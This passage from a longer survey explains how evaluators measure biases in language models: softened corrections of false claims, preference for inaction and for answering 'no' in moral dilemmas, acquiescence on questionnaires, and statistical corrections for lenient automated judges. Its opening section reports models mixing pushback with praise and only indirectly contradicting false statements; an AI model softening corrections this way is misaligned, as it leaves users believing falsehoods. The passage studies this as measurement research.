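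Models can also soften the corrections they give to users. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models by putting false statements into requests for study material or academic papers, in five languages. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, but usually fewer than half of the replies that pushed back said outright that the statement was wrong. The others used only indirect phrases, such as calling the statement an oversimplification. Of all replies, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or agreement.

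The researchers then showed replies to 300 people and asked them to rate the accuracy of the false statements before and after reading. These are the shares of ratings that marked a false statement as inaccurate afterwards:

| Type of reply | English speakers | German speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

An evaluation that records only whether a model pushed back would count both types of reply as successes. Even explicit refutation left more than half of the ratings uncorrected, perhaps because the replies averaged almost 47 lines and only two or three contained pushback. Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, the only replies that clearly changed ratings in the right direction began with affirmation and then pushed back indirectly. If the researchers divided participants equally, there were only about 25 people for each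 combination of language and reply type, so this difference needs a larger test.

Softening here can't be correcting an overclaim, because the researchers knew that every statement was false. They also started each model's reply with "Wait a minute", which increased pushback against false statements. Some of that improvement came with more pushback against true statements, so part of the effect was probably that the models disagreed with the user more readily.

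## Preference for inaction, shown by reversed questions

When a model answers "no" to a question about what to do, it may oppose the outcome, prefer to do nothing or simply favour the word "no". Suppose a charity asks for advice about its accounting software. In one version the subscription ends on Friday unless the charity renews it, and in the other it renews on Friday unless the charity cancels it. In each version, researchers can ask about acting or about doing nothing. Three models that each had only one of these tendencies would answer as follows:

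| Situation and question | Wants to drop the software | Prefers inaction | Favours "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends unless renewed: should we renew it? | No | No | No |
| Renews unless cancelled: should we cancel it? | Yes | No | No |
| Ends unless renewed: should we let it end? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Renews unless cancelled: should we let it renew? | No | Yes | No |

All three models give the same answer to the first question. The second question identifies the model that favors dropping the software, but only the last two questions distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no".

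*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each, without varying the question. Asked whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, GPT-4o said "yes" in 41.5% of its answers and o1-mini in 99.2%. Because "yes" meant both acting and saving more lives, these figures alone can't show whether o1-mini gave more weight to the number of lives, was readier to act or was readier to say "yes".

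### Balanced keying

Questionnaires have a similar problem, because some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Psychologists address this with balanced keying, which means wording half of the statements so that agreement indicates less of the trait. An anxiety test might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person would agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees regardless of content would agree with both.

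If F is a person's average answer to the forward statements, R the average answer to the reversed ones and m the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

habit of agreeing = (F + R) / 2 − m

Here are three people who answer on a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3:

| Person | F | R | Trait | Habit of agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxious | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Slightly anxious, slightly agreeable | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
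| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

A questionnaire with only forward statements would give all three the same score. The formulas hold only if the habit is equally strong for both kinds of statement and the reversed statements measure the opposite of the forward ones.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 language models and 20,993 people who had answered the same 300 personality items. Among people, those with high forward averages had low reversed averages, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among models the correlations ran from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that gave high numbers to one kind of statement usually gave high numbers to the other. The share of the variation between respondents that comes from the habit is

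(1 + correlation) / 2

which works out at 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they would be high even if the models had very similar personalities. Many of the models were small, and five gave the same number to every item. Across a wider set of personality and risk tests, the average bias of proprietary models was about half that of open ones, though still larger than the average person's. Some models were biased towards high answers and others towards low ones.

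Consistent answers do not rule out this problem. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models' answers agreed with one another well enough that a psychologist would normally conclude the test measured a real trait. On balanced tests, that agreement fell to about zero.

Some studies have found a more specific bias towards answering "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models favoured "no" whether it signalled agreement or disagreement. Replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes-or-no question in English increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* also found a negative bias when it compared yes-or-no answers with answers on a continuous scale.

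### Omission bias and status quo bias

Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. Status quo bias is a preference for keeping things as they are. In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people choose an option more often when it is presented as their current one. But keeping the current option usually means doing nothing, so either bias could produce that result.

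In 1992 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated preference for inaction from preference for the status quo, using stories in which things would change unless somebody acted. People reacted more strongly to bad outcomes of action than of inaction, whether the action changed the status quo or preserved it. Some apparent attachment to the status quo may therefore be reluctance to act.

The charity's software shows how status quo bias differs from omission bias. The status quo is having the software. If the subscription renews automatically, both biases favour letting it renew. If it ends on Friday unless someone renews it, status quo bias favours renewing it and omission bias favours letting it end.

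### Moral advice from models and people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how models and people answered the same dilemmas. The first of its four studies used 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. Thirteen of the dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, as in a decision about assisted suicide, and the other nine set it against self-interest, as in saving water during a drought. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

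In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. They were more altruistic than people overall, but only because of the cases where altruism required no action.

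The second study, with 474 people, repeated the dilemmas with reworded questions and found a separate bias towards "no" in most of the models. The third, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. One conflict involves someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A bias towards inaction would produce "no" when the question is whether to leave the call and "yes" when it is whether to stay on it. Answering "no" to both questions is contradictory and points to a bias towards "no".

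404 Media reports that in the Reddit conflicts, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. The size of the bias evidently depends on the model and the material. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, named GPT-4o as an exception to the "no" bias in the second study.

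The fourth study looked for a cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the raw model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that chatbot training introduced the biases, at least in Llama. Developers who train models on people's ratings might not notice the biases, because each answer can seem sensible to someone who sees only one wording.

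### The word "no" in newer models

Not all newer models tend to answer "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Huang also varied which answer came first in the prompt, to distinguish a preference for "yes" or "no" from a preference for the answer in a particular position.

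On a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. With extended reasoning, the score was 0.70 closer to zero.

GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, scored only −0.08 and seemed almost unbiased. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B and varied which letter stood for the affirmative answer. Luna now favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42. An aversion to the word "yes" may have offset this preference in the original wording.

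Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the neutral labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

Letting a model state its decision in its own words avoids most of these problems. In Huang's test, 97.5% of such answers committed to one course of action, and two automated judges from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both classified. But free text removes only the effect of the answer format, so a model that prefers inaction can still express that preference. To detect that preference, researchers have to change what happens if nobody acts.

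### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 218 moral scenarios with reversed questions. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the action version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model must say whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the omission version, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must say whether the driver will stop the friend. The model sees the versions separately and may answer only "yes" or "no".

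| Friend waits: have it killed? | Friend is about to act: stop it? | Result | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | The deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | The deer dies quickly in the first version and suffers in the second | Action bias |
| Yes | No | The deer dies quickly in both | Consistent |
| No | Yes | The deer suffers in both | Consistent |

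The omission rate is the share of pairs with two "no" answers, the action rate is the share with two "yes" answers, and the consistent rate is the share with one of each. The three rates add up to 100%. The consistent rate resembles the both-correct rate for clinical notes, except that neither outcome counts as correct here.

The benchmark measures omission bias, not status quo bias. A model that always chose the status quo, in which the deer is alive, would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the reversed one, so it would count as consistent.

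A coin toss would give an omission rate of 25%, an action rate of 25% and a consistent rate of 50%. Inconsistent answers can therefore come from indecision, and the balance between the first two rates shows whether there is a tilt. The last column below applies the measure for paired verdicts, where +1 means that every inconsistent pair favoured inaction and −1 that every one favoured action:

| Model | Omission rate | Action rate | Consistent rate | Direction |
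| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | +0.97 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | +0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | +0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | +0.95 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | +0.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | −0.19 |

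Gemini 2.0 Flash was inconsistent on 29% of pairs, nearly twice as many as Llama 3.1-70B, and mostly leaned towards action. Judged by omission rate alone, it would rank among the least biased models. For Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o, the numbers of the two kinds of inconsistent pair were close enough that the difference could be chance.

Larger models had lower omission rates than smaller ones in all three families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes. The rate fell from 55% to 30% for Gemma, from 49% to 11% for Llama and from 27% to 17% for Qwen.

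### Prompts that trade omission for action

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts that might reduce omission bias. These are the average results for the eight models in their main test:

| Prompt | Omission rate | Action rate | Consistent rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
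| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

The two prompts that asked models to start with a tentative answer made omission bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that models commit early to inaction and then rationalise it, whereas a model that first works out what matters morally can apply the same judgement to both versions of the question.

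Thinking step by step more than halved the omission rate but more than doubled the action rate, so only about half of the reduction in omissions became consistent answers. For Gemma-3-27B, the omission rate fell from 29.8% to 3.7% while the action rate rose from 4.6% to 23.4%, which changed the direction from +0.73 to −0.73. The prompt made the model somewhat more consistent, but it also replaced a bias towards inaction with an equally strong one towards action.

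The nearly equal averages of 14.0% and 14.3% also hide biases in opposite directions. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1-8B still had an omission rate of 38% and an action rate of 8%.

Lee and colleagues tracked 517 pairs that models had originally answered with two "no"s. After step-by-step thinking, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 switched to two "yes"s. Those 73 switches account for only part of the rise in the action rate. The prompt must also have changed at least 50 other pairs from consistent answers to two "yes"s.

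Asking Llama 3.1-70B for a moral principle had a similar drawback. The prompt cut the model's omission rate from 11.0% to 1.4% but raised its action rate from 4.6% to 19.4%, making it less consistent overall. For Llama 3.1-8B, the same prompt raised the omission rate from 49% to 90%. A developer would need to test any such prompt on each model and check the rates of omission, action and consistent answers.

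### Other explanations for two "no"s

The main weakness of the benchmark is that "no" means doing nothing in both versions. It uses the equivalents of the first two questions about the charity's software, so a model that always said "no" would have an omission rate of 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" twice in nearly all of its inconsistent pairs, but this may reflect a habit of saying "no", since it also had the strongest pull towards "no" in Huang's study. Gemini's action rate could likewise include a habit of saying "yes". Asking whether the driver will let the friend go ahead would separate these habits from a preference for acting or not acting, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

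The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary moral questions. Lee and colleagues began with 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, which GPT-5 rewrote as pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism, which judges actions by consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. The researchers kept a pair only if two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The mean omission rate was about 30% on the selected pairs, 17% on a random sample of all valid pairs and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. This selection makes it easier to compare models, but 30% is a poor estimate of how often models favour inaction in general.

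Selecting for disagreement probably also favours close calls. If a model rates two outcomes about equally, choosing inaction both times does little harm by its own standards and saves somebody the effort of acting. But if the model advises thousands of people, its tie-breaks will all favour whatever was already going to happen.

Two "no"s can also express a defensible moral view. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which is also a principle of some ethical theories. A driver might be unwilling to order the deer's death but also feel it would be wrong to overrule a friend who had decided to end its suffering. Lee and colleagues accept that their omission rate doesn't show whether action or inaction is morally better, although calling two "no"s a bias suggests an error.

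This defence works better for some scenarios than for others. In one scenario, a person who is short of money has promised to repay a relative. In the action version they have not started the repayment, and in the omission version a transfer will go through tomorrow unless they cancel it. A model that answers "no" both times advises breaking the promise in the first version and keeping it in the second. The duty to repay does not seem to depend on whether the transfer is already scheduled. Reporting omission rates separately for scenarios with and without serious harm would help show how much of the preference for inaction a moral distinction could justify.

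The results may also be weak evidence of how current models behave in normal use. Several of the models tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old. The main test required models to answer without explanation, while many people now use models that reason first. Since step-by-step reasoning changed both the size and the direction of the bias, newer models could be biased in either direction.

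### Status quo preference outside moral dilemmas

There is less evidence from other kinds of decision. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 30,000 tests set in various decision-making scenarios. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this set to test GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for a group of four biases, including status quo bias. Adding a trigger for a bias, such as an irrelevant number that might influence an estimate, shifted the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale.

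That average doesn't show how much of the shift came from status quo bias, or whether the four biases partly cancelled one another. Prompts intended to reduce the biases in this group slightly lowered accuracy.

A preference for inaction could affect policy advice, because most proposals would change something. Dolan reports that when Cheung and colleagues asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models were more likely than people to recommend keeping the law as it was. But keeping the law also meant doing nothing, so the example can't distinguish status quo bias from omission bias, or either from opposition to the proposal itself.

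A better test would compare two policies and describe each as the current law in half of the prompts. It would also vary whether a change needs a vote or happens automatically, as when a law expires in June unless parliament renews it. A model with a status quo bias would favour whichever policy was in force, while a model with an omission bias would favour whichever policy would result if parliament did nothing.

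## Automated judges with a tilt of their own, and how to correct for it

Many of the results so far, including those on political balance and defensive writing, depend on an automated judge. If the judge leans one way, its tilt becomes part of the result, and judging more answers won't remove it. But if people have labelled some of the answers, an evaluator can use those labels to measure the tilt and correct the total.

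### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of tilt. The researchers had each of 14 models write comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs the students had written. All 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid, and human experts also labelled the comments from six of the models. A comment counted as invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

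Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The rate of agreement with the experts hides this weakness because the experts considered 5,520 of the 5,973 comments valid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and caught 25% of the invalid ones would agree with the experts on 90.6% of all comments, while a program that accepted every comment would agree on 92.4%.

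Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. These rates imply about 82% agreement with the experts, so someone who chose a judge by agreement would probably have ranked it last. Its d′ is about 1.1, the same as for a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones, so it seems to be stricter rather than better at telling the two apart.

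The judges generally overestimated the share of comments that were valid, but the largest error by a single judge was an underestimate, 75.2% for Qwen Coder Plus when the experts' figure was 92.8%. An equally large overestimate was impossible for that model because the estimate could not exceed 100%.

The prompt may have made the judges more lenient, because it attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and the first comment in its example was valid. The judges are also old, and newer ones probably catch more mistakes. Jain and colleagues studied only programming feedback.

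### Majority votes and vetoes

Combining the judges by majority vote helped only partly. With the original data, the largest error for any of the six models was 14.8 percentage points. Much of this error came from the roughly 9.7% of verdicts that were unusable, mostly because of formatting faults. A comment needed eight of the 14 votes to count as valid, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. Repairing most of the gaps reduced the largest error to 4.8 points, but the majority vote still caught only 19.2% of invalid comments because most of the judges were lenient.

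The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The largest error fell to 2.8 points. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid comments but caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones, so a student would still see more than two thirds of the invalid comments. At these rates, it wrongly accepted about 313 of the labelled comments and wrongly rejected about 248. The veto's total was accurate mainly because these errors nearly cancelled, as Zephyr's did on hate speech.

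A veto also needs human labels, because the researchers found the best number of votes by comparing the results with the experts' labels. No voting rule can catch a mistake that every judge misses, which happened with at least 26% of the invalid comments. A stricter veto would also reject far more valid comments, because the 14 judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of them.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

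An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of error can correct the total without finding the individual mistakes. If θ is the true pass rate, then

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the valid answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the invalid answers that it accepts. This is the same equation as for the estimated share of hateful posts. Collecting the terms with θ gives

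observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts valid and invalid answers equally often.

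Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are valid, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25. The judge accepts 672 of the valid answers and 225 of the 300 invalid ones, so it reports a pass rate of 89.7%. The formula recovers the true rate:

(0.897 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.147 / 0.21 = 0.70

As with Zephyr's estimates of hate speech, real differences look too small. J is the fraction of the real difference that appears in the judge's scores, so a 10-point improvement would look like a 2.1-point one.

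Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. If the evaluator assumed a specificity of 0.20, the formula would return 0.097 / 0.16, or 61%, while an assumed specificity of 0.30 would give 76%. The formula can also give impossible results. With the original error rates, an observed pass rate of 73% would become −10%, and the evaluator could conclude that the assumed error rates were wrong or the sample was too small.

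Jain and colleagues applied the same equation to all their judges at once. They had 196 observed pass rates, one for each combination of judge and comment-writing model, and 42 unknowns: the true pass rate of each model and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. Their regression looks for values that reproduce the observed rates while staying close to what the human labels show. Without any labels, it was off by up to 15.8 points, because a high true pass rate with accurate judges can produce nearly the same observed rates as a lower true pass rate with lenient judges.

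The regression did about as well as the veto when it had labels for one model's comments, and with labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The researchers call this a twofold improvement on the veto, but that probably overstates the gain. Only one model was left for testing each time, so 1.2 is the average of six errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six.

### How many human labels the correction needs

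*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to automated judges and reporting an interval with the result. The method needs a calibration sample of correct and incorrect answers, each with a true label from people and a verdict from the judge. The correct answers are used to estimate the judge's sensitivity, and the incorrect ones to estimate its specificity.

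Like Zephyr's estimates, a judge's raw score is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For a judge that accepts 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones, the change happens at a true rate of about 95%, so even this very lenient judge would slightly underrate a model that was right 99% of the time.

The intervals that Lee and colleagues propose include the uncertainty from the calibration sample as well as from the answers under test. A standard approximation shows how the two combine. Let p be the observed pass rate on n answers, q₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct answers and q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ incorrect ones. Then

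standard error ≈ (1/J) × √[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀]

Suppose the true pass rate is 70% and people have labelled 200 random answers, 140 of them correct and 60 incorrect. The approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, are:

| Method | 1,000 answers judged | 10,000 answers judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with sensitivity 96%, specificity 25% (J = 0.21) | ±21 | ±19 |
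| Judge with sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% (J = 0.85) | ±5.2 | ±4.1 |
| The 200 human labels alone | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |

The weak judge's corrected score is still better than its raw score, which is about 20 points too high however many answers it judges. But the evaluator would do much better to ignore this judge and report the pass rate from the 200 human labels. Judging ten times as many answers barely improves the corrected score, because nearly all its uncertainty comes from the calibration sample.

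Lee and colleagues similarly conclude that a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. None of the judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, was accurate enough, although stronger judges came closer.

To narrow the interval, they also choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label. For the weak judge above, the formula gives an almost even split, while a random sample would be 70% correct. Labelling more incorrect answers would help because specificity is the less certain of the two rates.

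If the judge's error rates depend on something else, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the scores for short and long answers separately and then averaging them.

### One calibration sample for two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how correcting a judge's scores can go wrong when its error rates are measured once and reused for every model to save the cost of labelling more answers. The correction assumes that the judge is equally good at spotting every model's mistakes. If one model's mistakes are more persuasive, the judge will accept more of them.

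Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%. The judge accepts 96% of correct answers from either model, but it catches 50% of A's mistakes and only 25% of B's. The evaluator measures the error rates on A and uses them for both:

| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 70% | 65% | −5 points |
| Judge's raw score | 82.2% | 88.7% | +6.5 points |
| Score after shared correction | 70% | 84% | +14 points |

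The raw scores already put the wrong model ahead, and the correction more than doubles its apparent lead. When both models share the same error rates, the difference between their corrected scores is the raw difference divided by J. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can't reverse a wrong ranking and can only enlarge the gap. Judging more answers makes the wrong result look more certain.

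Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Two judges assessed answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. These are the values of J:

| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen 2.5's answers | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
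| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

In biology, both judges, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Because Mistral Large had this problem too, Gemma 4 favouring its own family can't be the whole explanation. Correcting any raw gap with Mistral Large's error rates on Gemma 3's biology answers would multiply the gap by more than ten, while using its rates on Qwen's answers would multiply it by 2.6. In one biology comparison, correcting with a shared calibration sample gave a difference that was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive.

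A correction can also be worse than none. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 points, and the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. Applying the same correction to both gave an estimate further from the true gap than the raw scores did, and its intervals missed the true gap more often.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting both J and the difference. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, an evaluator shouldn't use one calibration sample for both models. If it includes zero, sharing a sample may still be unsafe, partly because J adds sensitivity and specificity and so doesn't show which way the judge leans. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 65% on one model's answers, and 65% and 95% on another's. J is 0.60 for both. If both models are right half the time, the judge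 gives the first a pass rate of 65% and the second 35%, and correcting the second rate with the judge's error rates on the first model gives 0%. Evaluators should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the score with the judge's mean signed error. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). In its simplest form,

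estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's mean signed error on labelled answers

Suppose the judge passes 89.7% of 10,000 answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 89.5% while people pass 70%, so its mean signed error is +19.5 points. Subtracting that error from 89.7% gives an estimated human pass rate of 70.2%. This correction doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge doesn't make the result unstable.

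A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the weak judge in the margin-of-error example, with 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts, the margin would be about ±6.0 points, compared with ±19 for Rogan–Gladen and ±6.4 for the labels alone. For the better judge, it would be ±3.5, compared with ±4.1 for Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues applied several of these methods to automated judges in 2026 and, as Fiedler reports, also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts.

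PPI requires the labelled answers to resemble the answers under test. Lee and colleagues point out that when the share of correct answers differs between the two sets, PPI is biased but Rogan–Gladen is not, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose an evaluator reuses an old labelled set in which half the answers are wrong. The weak judge's mean signed error on that set is +35.5 points. Subtracting this from the judge's score of 89.7% gives 54%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give the true figure of 70%.

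PPI++ is therefore usually the better choice for an evaluator who can label a random sample of each model's answers. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labels come from a different mix of answers, but only if the judge is accurate and makes errors at the same rates on the labeled answers as on the ones being evaluated.

### Near-chance scores on TASTE

When a judge chooses between two options, a score near 50% could mean that it is guessing or that it has a consistent preference that differs from people's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher prefers. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least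 two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

The 19 models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5). On 92 pairs, the 95% margin for a model that guesses is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.10

so guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the very edge of this range, and with 19 models, one might well get that far by luck. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs.

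A score of 41% could also mean that Gemini mildly prefers the proposals that researchers disliked. If so, someone could reverse all its choices and get 59%, about as good as Fable 5. With so few pairs, we can't tell from the score alone whether this would work on new proposals.

Breaking down Fable 5's score gives better evidence of a contrary preference. Each proposal was a response to a prompt, in which a researcher described a problem. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score of 60% therefore implies only about four right answers on the 18 pairs from the same prompt:

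| Type of pair | Pairs | Fable 5's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts | 74 | 69% |
| Same prompt | 18 | about 23% |
| All | 92 | 60% |

A coin toss would get four or fewer right out of 18 only about 1.5% of the time. The group is small, and checking enough subgroups will turn up an odd one, but there is a plausible explanation. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt. Yet Baig and colleagues judged that the prompt had driven 42% of the models' choices in pairs from the same prompt, compared with 5% in other pairs. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 may therefore have had a fairly consistent preference for proposals that answered the prompt, which the overall score made look like weak judgement.

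Evaluators can look for such preferences by asking about each pair several times and in both orders. Reversing the order changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so part of what looks like a preference for a proposal is a preference for its position. A model that is guessing will often change its choice, while one with a contrary preference will keep choosing the proposal that people rejected. But a model that always prefers the longer proposal would also be consistent, and might score 50% if length was unrelated to people's choices. An evaluator would have to compare the chosen and rejected proposals to find out what the model favours.

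### When the labels share the tilt

All these corrections rely on the human labels being correct. If the labels have the same tilt as the judge, the corrected score will have it too. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and 100 of the 300 wrong ones are so convincing that both the human labellers and the judge accept them. The labellers mark 800 answers as correct. The judge accepts 672 of the 700 correct answers, the 100 convincing wrong answers and 100 of the other 200 wrong answers, for a raw pass rate of 87.2%.

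| | Measured against the labels | Measured against the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 80% | 70% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 96.5% | 96% |
| Judge's specificity | 50% | 33% |
| J | 0.465 | 0.293 |

Rogan–Gladen gives (0.872 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.465, which is 80%. PPI also gives 80%, because it subtracts the 7.2 points by which the judge exceeds the labels. This estimate is 10 points too high, and labelling more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The shared tilt also makes the judge look more reliable than it is, so checking J would be falsely reassuring.

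The corrections can also introduce a tilt. If a perfect judge passed 70% of the same answers, its sensitivity against the labels would be 87.5% and its specificity 100%, and the correction would raise its score to 80%. In general, these methods estimate how often the labellers would pass the answers, whether or not the labellers are right.

Agreement between labellers doesn't solve this problem, because people who share a preference will agree. In TASTE, one researcher supplied the preferred choice for 38 of the 92 pairs, and two together supplied 65. Other researchers often agreed with them, so the labels probably don't just reflect two people's personal preferences. But all ten researchers came from two organisations, Constellation and MATS, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their views may not represent the field. If safety researchers in general overrate a fashionable method, a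 model that rated it correctly would lose points.

To detect a shared tilt, evaluators need evidence that doesn't depend on the same people's judgement. For programming feedback, they could plant known mistakes in valid comments, much as the clinical test replaced a sentence in a correct note. For research proposals, they could run some of the experiments. Baig and colleagues cite earlier studies that measured research taste by experimental results. This method also has limits, because quick, cheap experiments are easier to score than proposals whose value may take years to become clear.

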